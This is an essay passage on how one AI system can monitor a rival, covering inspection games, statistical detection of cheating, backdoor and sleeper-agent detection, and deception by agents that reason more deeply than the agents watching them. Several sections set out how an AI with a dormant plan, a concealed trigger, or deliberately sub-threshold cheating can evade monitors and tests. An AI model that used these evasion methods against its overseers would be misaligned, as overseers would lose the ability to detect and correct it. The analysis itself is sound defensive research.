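Rivalry can also give A a reason to accuse B falsely. A's firm may gain customers when B's firm gets into trouble, whereas Robinson gains nothing when Friday loses his pay. If A accuses B on a night when B complied, A loses about 1 point and B loses 8. A's firm may think this worthwhile, so the auditor would have to read disputed logs itself and fine A heavily for accusations that prove false.

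### Could the rivals manage without an auditor?

A can't set its own tests, because it would know the answers. B can't be relied on to test A either, although it knows when it has exceeded the limit. In Rahman's equivalent case, Friday is the boss and pays Robinson's wage. On a day when Friday had planned to shirk, he would work instead. Robinson would truthfully report that Friday had worked, the report wouldn't match the plan, and Friday would save the wage. B would have the same reason to skip its staged overruns. Whenever A caught a real overrun, B could also claim that it had been a test.

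Cryptography can prevent the false claim. Each night, B commits to a secret random number, and A then sends a random number of its own. The two numbers together determine whether the night is a test, so neither system can rig the draw. B knows the result immediately, but A learns it only when B reveals its number after A has reported. This doesn't force B to carry out the overrun or settle who pays.

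Rahman also describes a contract without a tester. Friday chooses at random whether to work, and afterwards he and Robinson each report what Friday did. On days when Robinson monitors, he gets paid if the reports agree, and Friday gets paid if both men report that he worked. The total payment varies, so an outsider, whom Rahman calls a budget breaker, has to supply or absorb the difference. The firms behind A and B could each put down a deposit and forfeit part of it to a charity when the reports disagree. A bank could hold the deposits without seeing any logs.

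This arrangement is fragile. B will choose at random only if exceeding the limit and keeping to it are worth exactly the same to B, so a small mistake about B's payoffs can lead B to exceed the limit every night or never. An auditor who gives secret instructions can make following them strictly better than disobeying. Rivals therefore don't need an independent tester, though the arrangement is sturdier with one. They do need an outsider to take or supply money. With or without a tester, the arrangement fails if B tells A the answers so that A needn't read anything.

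The monitor also needs a reason to be honest. Rahman shows that a monitor and two workers can arrange payments among themselves that always add up to zero. The monitor then has no money at stake and no reason to misreport the results. This could be possible for A and B if a third firm's system shared the pool. Hurwicz suggests that ambition can also be a motive. In one of his examples, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials caught them in a sting operation that advanced the officials' own careers.

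### The power to prevent harm

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, analyze oversight in terms of how control is divided among agents. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if the agent had, at some point before it, a strategy that would have avoided all harm whatever the others did. A decision process has peer k-oversight if, for each harmful outcome that could occur, at least k agents would be responsible.

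In the main example, six factories stand beside three lakes, here called X, Y and Z. Each factory in turn must dump one load of pollutant into one of two lakes. Factories 1 and 4 can use X or Y, factories 2 and 5 can use Y or Z, and factories 3 and 6 can use X or Z. The fish in a lake die only if the lake receives four loads.

If one AI agent controls all six factories, it can always save the fish by spreading the loads evenly, so the process has one-oversight. Now suppose three agents each control two factories: 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. After the first three factories have dumped their loads, there are two possibilities.

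- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads, and the fish are safe.
- One lake has two loads, another has one and the third has none. Only the lake with two loads is in danger. Two of the remaining factories can reach it, and different agents control them. Either agent can save the fish by using its factory's other lake.

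So if fish die, two agents could each have prevented it. Two agents are enough for the same level of oversight. Suppose one controls factories 1 to 3 and the other controls factories 4 to 6. Either can put one load into each lake, and the other can then add at most two loads to any one lake.

Mohsen and Naumov proved that this holds in general. If any division of control over a process gives k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. In their proof, they number every point in the process, with 0 for harm. Each step lowers the number by at most one, and every decision includes at least one option that doesn't lower it. Agent 1 controls the points numbered 1, agent 2 those numbered 2, and so on up to k. A process that starts at k or higher must pass through every agent's number to reach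 harm, and each agent can keep the number from going lower.

Mohsen and Naumov argue that two-oversight protects against a single rogue agent, and that k + 1 responsible agents protect against k rogues working together. This is true only if the remaining agent uses its power to prevent the harm. They count an agent as responsible if it could have prevented the harm, whether or not it wanted to.

Making more agents responsible for preventing harm can weaken each agent's reason to act. Suppose that preventing harm costs an agent 1 point, and that each agent loses 10 if harm occurs. A single agent will always prevent it. Two agents may each rely on the other to act. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each acts nine times in ten, and harm occurs one time in a hundred. With three agents, harm occurs about three times in a hundred. Extra agents are more useful against accidental failures.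 If two agents both try to prevent harm and each fails independently one time in twenty, both fail one time in four hundred.

Hurwicz calls somebody who is both able and inclined to stop misconduct an "intervenor". A isn't even able to at present, because it receives B's log after the job has run. Under two-oversight, a job that might take B over the limit couldn't start until A approved it. A could still approve jobs without reading them, so the auditor would have to plant some requests that A ought to refuse. A could also refuse legitimate jobs to slow down its rival, which wouldn't count against A under Mohsen and Naumov's definition unless somebody had classed the delay as a harm.

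## When a hidden plan can be detected from behaviour

Even a diligent and honest monitor can report only what the evidence supports. In the inspection game, an examination either exposed an overrun or missed it, but B could also make its overruns look like those of an honest system. Honest jobs sometimes run longer than planned because nobody can predict exactly how much computing they need. Suppose 5 per cent of an honest system's jobs run over, and B raises the figure to 10 per cent by secretly doing extra work. No single overlong job shows that B is cheating, so A has to judge from the pattern of overruns whether B is following the agreed policy.

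### Weighing two explanations

Statisticians compare two explanations with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations if B is cheating divided by their probability if B is honest. If Q is the cheating policy, P is the honest one and x is what A observed, then:

likelihood ratio = Q(x) / P(x)

An overlong job has a probability of 0.10 if B is cheating and 0.05 if B is honest, so each one multiplies the likelihood ratio of cheating to honesty by 2. Each normal job multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If 11 of 220 independent jobs are overlong, the ratio is about 0.025, so the record is 40 times more probable if B is honest. If 20 are overlong, the ratio is about 21. If one system in ten cheats, a record with 20 overlong jobs raises the probability that B is cheating from 10 to 70 per cent.

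A can test for cheating by raising the alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, shows that no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer cheaters.

In this example, the ratio rises with the number of overlong jobs, so A only has to count them. If A raises the alarm when 20 or more of 220 jobs are overlong, it accuses 0.8 per cent of honest systems and misses 29 per cent of cheating ones. Lowering the threshold to 19 cuts the misses to 22 per cent but raises false alarms to 1.5 per cent.

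Counting is the best test for any event rate above 5 per cent, so A can use it without knowing how much B cheats. But A must know which event to count and how often honest systems produce it. If the honest rate were really 6 per cent, A would accuse 4.3 per cent of honest systems at the threshold of 20, over five times as many as it expected.

### How much watching it takes

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how quickly evidence builds up. It is the average amount that one observation adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio when B is in fact cheating:

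D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

Here it equals 0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln (0.90/0.95), or 0.0207. It is zero if both policies give every event the same probability, and infinite if cheating can produce an event that honest conduct never does.

If A fixes the share of cheaters it is willing to miss, its false-alarm rate can shrink exponentially as observations accumulate, at a speed given by the divergence. This result is called Stein's lemma, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* derives a rule of thumb from it for the number of observations, n:

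n ≈ ln (1 / false-alarm rate) / D(Q‖P)

For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this is 4.61/0.0207, or about 220 jobs. If B raises the rate of overlong jobs to only 6 per cent, the divergence falls to 0.00099 and A needs about 4,600 jobs. B's excess is a fifth as large, but detecting it takes 21 times as many jobs, because the divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of the excess.

If B runs 20 jobs a night and A reads 21 per cent of the logs, A needs 52 nights to see 220 jobs and three years to see 4,600. By then, B will have had about 50 extra overlong jobs in the first case and 220 in the second. Slow cheating gains B less each night but more in total before A can expect to notice.

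These numbers are estimates based only on the error exponent, the rate at which errors shrink as the sample grows. With either 220 or 4,600 jobs, A would still miss a quarter of cheaters or slightly more. To cut the misses to 5 per cent, A would need about 425 jobs in the first case and 8,100 in the second.

*Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) gives an example in which such estimates are far off. An event has a probability of either 60 or 25 per cent, and a tester has 50 observations to decide which. If the tester limits one kind of error to 0.76 per cent, the best test makes the other kind 0.3 per cent of the time. Stein's lemma puts this second error rate at one in a million, and another standard exponent puts it at 12.6 per cent. The paper's own formula, which corrects for sample size, gives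 0.5 per cent.

A can save time by updating the ratio after every job and stopping as soon as it is high or low enough. This method, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, would need about half as many jobs on average. But if one faulty processor delays a whole night's work, the overlong jobs come in clusters and give A less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The calculations also assume that B hasn't planted false entries in its log.

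### A plan that changes nothing yet

Suppose B plans to take most of the shared pool the first time A's firm has an outage, and follows the agreed policy exactly until then. Everything A sees before the outage is equally probable whether or not B has this plan, so each job leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged and the divergence between the two cases is zero.

An inequality in the MIT notes limits how much a test's alarm rates can differ between two policies, given the divergence between them. When the divergence is zero, the rates must be the same, so any test is as likely to flag an honest system as one with a dormant plan. More logs or better analysis won't change this. If A initially estimated that one system in ten had such a plan, its estimate should be the same after a million clean jobs.

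A long clean record is strong evidence that an AI isn't cheating steadily, but the AI could still start cheating later. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that thinks its AI has an even chance of having harmful goals, and assumes that a harmful AI would misbehave in 1 per cent of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the company would put the odds of harmful goals at less than one in 20,000. This estimate depends on the assumption that a harmful AI would misbehave at a steady rate. The paper also gives the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and later rejected them after a firmware update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect.

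Many plans require preparation, such as copying files or reserving processors, which A may notice. The argument applies fully only to plans that need no preparation or whose preparation looks the same as ordinary work.

### Staging the moment

An auditor could fake an outage at A's firm and see what B does. This works if the auditor guesses the right trigger and B can't tell the fake from a real outage.

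Kovařík and colleagues calculate how well testing can work in the best case, where the AI can't distinguish tests from real use. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests, releases the AI only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. The AI gains from misbehaving in real use and gets nothing from complying, but it has to misbehave at the same rate in both settings. The best rate for the AI is about one task in a thousand, and the tests then catch it 63 per cent of the time. If it passes, it misbehaves in about 10 of the 10,000 uses. An AI that could recognise the tests would pass them all and then misbehave in all 10,000 uses.

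Running more tests doesn't help, however, if real use is likely to include some sign that no test contains, because the AI can comply whenever it doesn't see the sign. Kovařík and colleagues suggest restricting what the AI sees in real use so that it matches the tests. For the plan above, this would mean keeping B from learning whether A's firm has had an outage. But B reads A's logs as part of mutual monitoring, and they would probably show an outage, which is the sign B is waiting for. A could fake an outage convincingly to test B only by falsifying its own logs, and the agreement relies on those logs being true.

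### Looking inside

A plan that has not yet affected B's behaviour may still exist in its program, so access to B's internals could reveal it. Researchers study this with "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that ordinary testing is unreliable for such models because they behave correctly on most inputs and the test set may not include the trigger.

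*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between simple contrasting prompts, such as ones about whether it was doing something dangerous, and looked for the same difference on new inputs. The detector's AUROC for identifying triggered behaviour was over 99 per cent, meaning that, given one triggered and one ordinary input, it rated the triggered one as more suspicious over 99 per cent of the time.

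However, this detector reacts when the trigger appears, so it might stop B as it defects but wouldn't warn A months earlier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection as different problems. It also warns that the detector may fail on other kinds of model, or on one trained to defeat it.

Other methods look for the trigger in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models with planted triggers. These models tend to memorise the training examples used to plant the trigger, and they often react to fragments of it. The scanner extracts memorised text and ranks pieces of it as possible triggers. It works best when the hidden behaviour is a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that for the more varied task of writing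 insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. If B formed a plan that nobody had planted, there might be no memorised examples to find.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Their method doesn't rely on memorised examples. One of their suspect models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7. Another model responded only to two political cues together, and its triggers scored only 7. Because near misses also stand out, a tester may get close to the trigger without knowing it in advance. The tester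 still needs a trustworthy model for comparison and access to the suspect's internals.

No method can guarantee detection in general. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which an attacker alters a program so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen input and almost nowhere else. A defender receives the program's complete description and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. They proved that a defender can do this efficiently for any class of programs simple enough to learn efficiently from examples. For programs in general, the task is infeasible under certain cryptographic assumptions. These results assume that the attacker hides the change as well as possible, so B's plan might be much easier to find.

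### Choosing what counts as normal

Once a plan does affect behaviour, how easily A can detect it depends on what honest behaviour looks like, which the parties can partly influence. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) models a supervisor who gives an agent a reference policy, the conduct the supervisor expects. The supervisor sees which states the agent passes through, but not the actions it takes. An agent with a different goal may deviate and hope that the supervisor will attribute the deviation to chance. The divergence from the reference policy measures how implausible that explanation is.

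In a four-state example, the agent starts in one state and moves to one of three others. The supervisor wants it to reach state 1 or 2 at least 90 per cent of the time, and the agent secretly wants to reach state 3 at least 10 per cent of the time. Under one possible reference policy, the agent lands in state 3 by chance 10 per cent of the time. The agent can get what it wants by following that policy, so its divergence from the policy is zero.

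The supervisor can instead achieve its goal by prescribing an action that never leads to state 3. An honest agent would then never visit state 3, so the divergence is infinite. If the agent went there in one run out of ten, the supervisor would have a 99 per cent chance of catching it within 44 runs, and would never accuse an honest agent. The supervisor still couldn't detect a dormant plan while it waited, but would detect it at the first forbidden step.

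Most cases are less clear-cut. Karabag and colleagues also simulate an agent trying to reach a forbidden square on a 20-by-20 grid, where 30 per cent of moves go astray. When the reference policy prescribes a narrow route, even the least conspicuous deviation has a divergence of 2.975. With a looser policy, this falls to 0.899, so the supervisor would need roughly three times as many runs to detect the deviation.

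Ideally, the supervisor would choose the policy that makes the least conspicuous deviation as conspicuous as possible while still getting its own task done. Finding that policy is computationally hard in general. A simpler approach is to choose, among the policies that get the task done, the one least likely to produce the forbidden outcome by chance. This did as well as a more elaborate method on a small grid, but in another four-state example it reached a divergence of 1.22 when 1.30 was possible, and the gap can be much larger. Both approaches require the supervisor to know what the agent might secretly want, and A may have only a rough idea of what B wants.

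### What strictness costs rivals

A supervisor can impose a strict policy on a subordinate, but A and B must agree on one and both follow it. For instance, they could agree to plan their jobs more cautiously so that fewer run over. The table shows how many jobs A would then need to see, and its first two rows use the rule of thumb. In each case, A misses a quarter of cheaters or slightly more. The false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent in the first two rows and zero in the last.

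| Overlong jobs in honest work | Jobs needed if cheating adds 1 percentage point | Jobs needed if it adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,600 | 220 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 80 |
| None | 140 | 27 |

To reach 1 per cent, each firm would have to set aside more computing power than most jobs use, or turn away jobs whose length is hard to predict. This would be harder on the firm with less regular business, which might suspect its rival of proposing the rule for that reason.

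The last row also requires that honest systems never make mistakes. If a faulty meter wrongly recorded one job in 10,000 as overlong, and A treated every such job as proof of cheating, A would falsely accuse B about once every six and a half years. A single false accusation could start a round of retaliation.

The payoffs from the inspection game give a rough idea of how much a stricter rule is worth. When both systems commit to just enough inspection to deter cheating, each loses about 0.2/d points a night, where d is the detection probability. A stricter rule that raised d from 0.5 to 1 would reduce each system's loss by 0.2 points a night, so neither should accept the rule if following it would lose them more than that in work. If d were only 0.05, inspection wouldn't deter cheating, and both systems would cheat every night and lose 8 points each. A rule that raised d to 0.5 would then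 be worth up to 7.6 points a night to each of them, enough to justify giving up a good deal of flexibility.

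## False trails and the limits of modelling a rival

Counting overlong jobs helps A only if B's log is accurate, and B writes the log. So for each piece of evidence, A has to consider how easily B could have produced it while cheating.

### Evidence that a rival can manufacture

By Bayes' rule, A should multiply the odds that B has cheated by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. If B always files a clean log, whether or not it has cheated, the ratio for a clean log is 1, so seeing one should not change A's odds.

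Now suppose the electricity supplier sends A the readings from B's meter. The reading is normal on 95 per cent of nights when B complies, but on only 20 per cent of nights when it cheats, because B can't disguise the extra load on the rest. A normal reading therefore multiplies the odds that B is cheating by 0.20/0.95, which would lower a 10 per cent chance of cheating to 2.3 per cent.

A signal that B can always fake is still informative if B would lose more by faking it than it would gain by cheating. B gains 2 points from an unnoticed overrun. If B lost 3 points by tampering with the meter, it wouldn't tamper, but if it lost only 1, it would tamper and end up 1 point ahead. The loss has to fall mainly on systems that cheat. A certificate that any system could buy for the same price would be weak evidence, because a cheating system has at least as much reason to buy one.

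### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) worked out how much such a message can convey when the two sides want similar but not identical things. The sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges can be narrower when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in part of the proof, but the theorem was right.

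For example, suppose B needs between 0 and 100 extra units of computing power tonight, with every amount equally likely, and A can lend it some. A wants to lend exactly what B needs, but B would like 10 units more. If A believed exact figures, B would overstate its need by 10. B can therefore credibly convey only whether it needs more or less than 30 units. A lends 15 units if B reports a low need and 65 if it reports a high one. If B needs exactly 30, it would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If it needs less than 30, it prefers to report a low need, and if it needs more, it prefers to report a high one.

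If B wanted only 5 units too many, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If B wanted 25 or more too many, A should ignore whatever B said.

A and B will find it harder to talk honestly about whether B has cheated. If some message made A less likely to inspect, a B that had cheated would send it, so A can't let a plain denial affect where it looks. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the general result that in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side gets what it would have got if nobody had spoken. The result doesn't cover all rivals, and A and B both want to avoid wasted work, so other things they tell each other may be useful.

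Language models lie more when lying could benefit them, but they also lie when it couldn't. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, had eight models, all now outdated, choose one of two actions and then write a message to another player. Nobody told them to lie. Claude Opus misreported its action in 32 of 144 runs when the players' interests conflicted, 8 when their interests coincided, and 5 when the other player had already chosen, so a lie could not change the outcome. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 23, 19 and 0, so it lied almost as often when the players' interests coincided as when they conflicted.

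### False trails that use up resources

A false trail can work even against an observer who expects one, provided that laying it takes resources. In 1879 a group of American oil producers built a 110-mile pipeline to get round Standard Oil, which controlled most of the transport, and commissioned fake surveys so that Standard couldn't tell which route to block. Hendricks and McAfee (2006) use this case in *Feints* to introduce a model of an attacker who divides one unit of force between two targets. Only the attacker knows which target matters more. The defender sees a signal of which target is getting the larger force, then divides its own unit of force between them.

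The defender can't ignore the signal. If it did, the attacker would have no reason to waste force on a decoy and would send everything to the real target, which would make the signal accurate. The defender can't fully trust the signal either, because the attacker would exploit that trust.

The table shows three cases in which only one target matters and the attacker's payoff is its own force there minus the defender's.

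| Signal of which force is larger | Attacker's force at the real target | Defender's average force there | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost useless | Nearly all | Half | 0.5 |
| Names each target with a probability equal to its share of the force | Any share | The same share | 0 |
| Almost always right | All, or just under half | Three-quarters, or one-quarter | 0.25 |

In the last case, the defender sends three-quarters of its force wherever the signal points. An all-out attack yields 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the attacker sends just over half its force to the decoy as a feint, the signal points to the decoy and the attack yields about 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The attacker therefore randomises between the two. If the defender doesn't mind risk, the attacker feints half the time, so the signal identifies the real target only half the time, even though it almost always identifies the larger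 force.

So a better signal helps the defender up to a point and then helps the attacker. Hendricks and McAfee proved that once the signal is more revealing than in the middle row, the attacker prefers it to be more revealing still, because a smaller decoy can then trigger the false reading. This matters to A if B could overrun on either of two clusters and A's instruments show only which cluster is busier. More precise versions of those instruments could let B mislead A with a smaller decoy, so A would do better with an instrument that shows what the jobs are for.

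The ability to mislead can also hurt whoever has it. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) model a weak nation that may be building a nuclear bomb, and a stronger enemy that relies on intelligence signals to decide whether to attack. If the weak nation has better technology for disrupting those signals, its payoff falls and it becomes more likely to admit inspectors. This is probably because the enemy trusts a reassuring signal less when the weak nation could have tampered with it. B might likewise benefit from giving up control of its own meter.

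### False trails that cost almost nothing

Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies assembled a fictitious army near Dover, with inflatable tanks, plywood aircraft and heavy fake radio traffic, to suggest an invasion at Calais. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings began. Hendricks and McAfee treat this as a costly feint, partly because the Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) treats the deception as close to cheap talk, which makes its success harder to explain. Why would the Germans believe an enemy's message that cost so little to fake? And if the Allies expected the trick to work, why didn't they feint at Normandy and invade at Calais, the better landing site?

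Crawford's answer is that some players reason in a fixed number of steps, others are fully sophisticated, and no player knows which kind they face. Players who reason in steps start from the literal meaning of a message. A level-1 sender lies because it expects the receiver to believe the message, a level-1 receiver expects that lie, a level-2 sender expects the receiver to anticipate the lie, and so on. Sophisticated players know how common each kind is and choose their best response to the mixture.

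Suppose B can overrun on the main cluster for 3 points or on the backup cluster for 2, and A can check only one of them. A loses whatever B gains. If B reasons in steps, it always thinks it knows where A will look, so it leaves whatever trail it thinks will send A to the backup and overruns on the main cluster.

When A sees a particular trail, it should check the main cluster if more than 40 per cent of the systems that lay such a trail reason in steps, because the two risks are equal at 40 per cent (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2). A sophisticated B can work this out, so it overruns on the backup and gets 2 points every time. A has judged the odds correctly but loses to the rarer threat because it is guarding against the more common and more damaging one. This would also explain why the Allies settled for Normandy, since a sophisticated defender has good reason to guard Calais.

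If sophisticated players are common on both sides, however, the trail makes no difference. In this example, A would check the main cluster 60 per cent of the time, and B would gain an average of 1.2 points wherever it overran. A false trail that is easy to lay therefore works only if the population includes some simpler players, but the player it deceives need not be one of them.

People do seem to reason in steps like these. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) describes an experiment in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, but in one version the sender wanted a choice 2 higher. In equilibrium the receiver should have ignored the report, but reports still rose with the true number, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. Many senders and receivers behaved as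 if they reasoned at levels 1 to 3. A level-1 sender adds 2 to the true number, a level-1 receiver subtracts 2 from the report, and a level-2 sender adds 4, as far as the scale allows.

### Depth of mentalising

An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of layers of "what it thinks I think" that it can model. Computer scientists describe this with the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent can't see the full state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses actions with later rewards in mind. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about the other agent's type, which consists of that agent's preferences and its beliefs, possibly including beliefs about the first agent.

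Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, number the levels from −1:

- A level −1 agent models nobody and treats other agents' actions as part of the environment.
- A level 0 agent assumes that the other agent is at level −1, and infers its preferences from what it does.
- A level 1 agent assumes that the other is at level 0, so it can also work out what the other believes and how its own actions will change those beliefs.

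In general, an agent at level k models its rival as an agent at level k − 1. It can't correctly model a rival at level k + 1, because that rival's reasoning contains a complete model of the level k agent. The level k agent's model of its rival would have to include a model of itself, which would need another model of the rival, and so on without end.

Bayes' rule can't help an agent recognise a type of rival it hasn't considered, because the rule only divides probability among the types it has. If all of those fit the evidence badly, the least bad one still ends up with most of the probability. A level-k agent can therefore become almost certain of something false even if it applies the rule correctly.

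### Steering a shallower rival

A deeper agent can exploit a shallower one because it can simulate how the shallower one will react. Alon and colleagues break the delayed benefit of an action into a chain. The action changes the victim's belief, the belief changes what the victim does, and that changes the deceiver's later reward. A deceiver will give up some reward now if the chain brings it more later. *AI Deception* defines sustained deception as a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth to the sender's advantage.

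Alon and colleagues simulated this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver is at level 0 and considers two sorts of level −1 sender. A greedy sender starts with an offer near zero and raises it after refusals until it reaches its limit, so the receiver should keep refusing until the offers stop rising. The other sort makes random offers that refusing doesn't affect, so the receiver should accept every one.

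A level 1 sender knows all this, so it opens with a fairly high offer. A greedy sender would be very unlikely to make such an offer, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, so the receiver sees nothing inconsistent and keeps accepting. Depending on how greedy it was, the sender kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, and the receiver continued to believe until the end that the offers were random.

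### Noticing deception without understanding it

The receiver can notice that something is wrong even though it can't work out what the sender is doing. Alon and colleagues compare this to a parasite that enters an ants' nest disguised as an ant. The guards may not see through the disguise, but they can notice that the visitor is eating and not working.

Their anomaly detector applies two tests to each type that the agent can model. The first checks whether the other agent's actions are typical of that type. If the type's actions don't depend on what happened earlier, the detector compares how often each action occurs with how often that type would take it. Otherwise, it simulates many sequences of actions that the type might produce, then compresses them and the real sequence with gzip, a standard file-compression program, because a sequence with too much repetition compresses more than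 a random one would.

The second test compares the agent's total reward so far with the totals it would expect against that type. This test is harder to evade, because a deceiver in a competitive game usually gains by leaving its victim with less. The detector permanently rules out any type that fails either test, and raises the alarm when no types are left. Unlike Bayes' rule, which only weighs the types against one another, the detector can therefore find that none of them fits well enough.

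After an alarm, the agent stops acting on its beliefs about its rival and switches to a defensive policy called grim trigger, which is meant as a threat. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every later offer, so both sides get nothing from then on. A deeper agent can simulate its victim, so it can foresee the refusals and avoid provoking them.

At one setting, the detector cut the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total within the expected range. Eventually it repeated itself too much and set off the alarm. At most settings, the greediest sender would not play at all, because it would have given up more to pass the tests than it could gain.

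A more equal split didn't always raise the receiver's reward. Against the less greedy sender, some settings left the reward about the same as it had been without a detector, but others cut it by more than half.

### The hidden-matrix game

The second game is zero-sum. At the start, one of two payoff tables is picked at random, and only the row player may learn which. In each of 12 rounds, the row player chooses top or bottom while the column player chooses left, middle or right. Each then sees what the other chose, but neither learns its score until the end. The table shows the row player's gain, which is the column player's loss.

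| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Matrix 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose chance has picked matrix 1. A level −1 row player assumes the column player chooses at random, so it prefers top, which averages 2 points, to bottom, which averages 0.67. A level 0 column player sees top, infers matrix 1 and chooses the middle column, where it loses nothing.

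A level 1 row player opens with bottom to suggest matrix 2. The column player then chooses left, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4. The row player can keep up the bluff without losing points, since top and bottom give the same payoff in the left column. On average, the row player finished 7 points ahead per round, out of a possible 8.

A level 2 column player recognises the bluff and chooses right, so the row player loses 2 points by playing bottom. The row player can't model a column player that understands the bluff, so it attributes these choices to random noise and keeps losing.

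The scores are hidden, so the row player can't test its reward, but the detector lets it notice that the column player keeps choosing right, which a level 0 player would hardly ever do. The row player then switches to minimax, the policy that makes its worst possible result as good as possible. This protects it even though it never learns how its rival was beating it. In matrix 1, minimax means playing top, as an honest row player would. The column player's best response is the middle column, and both sides get zero.

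### Two limits of the detector

A deeper agent can plan around the detector. Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the detector works, so it can calculate what would trigger the alarm and stop just short. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The detector limits how much a deceiver can take, but doesn't make it honest, and the deceiver may learn a new way to deceive in response. The detector also offers little protection against a rival that behaves perfectly until the last round. Crawford mentions an earlier model by Joel Sobel in which a hostile sender tells the truth until a lie is valuable enough, then uses up the trust it has earned.

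An over-sensitive detector, on the other hand, flags deceit where there is none. In the ultimatum game, strict settings often raised the alarm even when the sender really was random. The receiver then refused money it could have had and gained nothing in return, because a random sender doesn't respond to threats. The detector can also react to an honest mistake, an error in the agent's own model, or a partner that is more generous than expected. Alon and colleagues suggest that something similar might contribute to paranoia in people.

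No setting was best against every sender. To choose the right one, the receiver would have to know which kind of sender it faced, but it needs the detector because it doesn't know that.

### When neither side knows which is deeper

Neither A nor B can easily find out which of them reasons more deeply. If A's predictions about B keep coming true, B may reason less deeply than A, or it may reason more deeply and be behaving as A expects until a surprise is worthwhile. In the hidden-matrix game, the row player thought it was fooling the column player while the column player was exploiting it.

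A can also lose by reasoning too deeply. Crawford retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao must choose between an easy main road and the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along Huarong Road and waits there. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a decoy, takes Huarong Road and walks into the ambush. Likewise, if B overstates its need for computing power by 10 units and A deducts 20, A's estimate is 10 units too low, which is as large an error as if it had believed B.

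A is safest using methods that work however deeply its rival reasons. If A uses a random draw to check the main cluster 60 per cent of the time and the backup cluster otherwise, B gains an average of 1.2 points from an overrun on either. B can't improve on this even if it has A's entire program, as long as it can't predict the draw. A gives up the chance to do better against a naive B, which would always overrun on the main cluster.

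A can also track its own output, since B's overruns slow A down and B doesn't write those records. Suppose A normally finishes 100 jobs a night, with a standard deviation of 5, and sets its alarm so that an honest B would trigger it 1 per cent of the time. If A checks a single night, B can reduce A's output by about 12 jobs before the chance of an alarm reaches one-half. If A adds up 100 nights, a loss of just over one job a night gives the same chance. This assumes that the nights are independent and that A knows its normal rate. A then knows roughly how much B can still take without much risk of an alarm.

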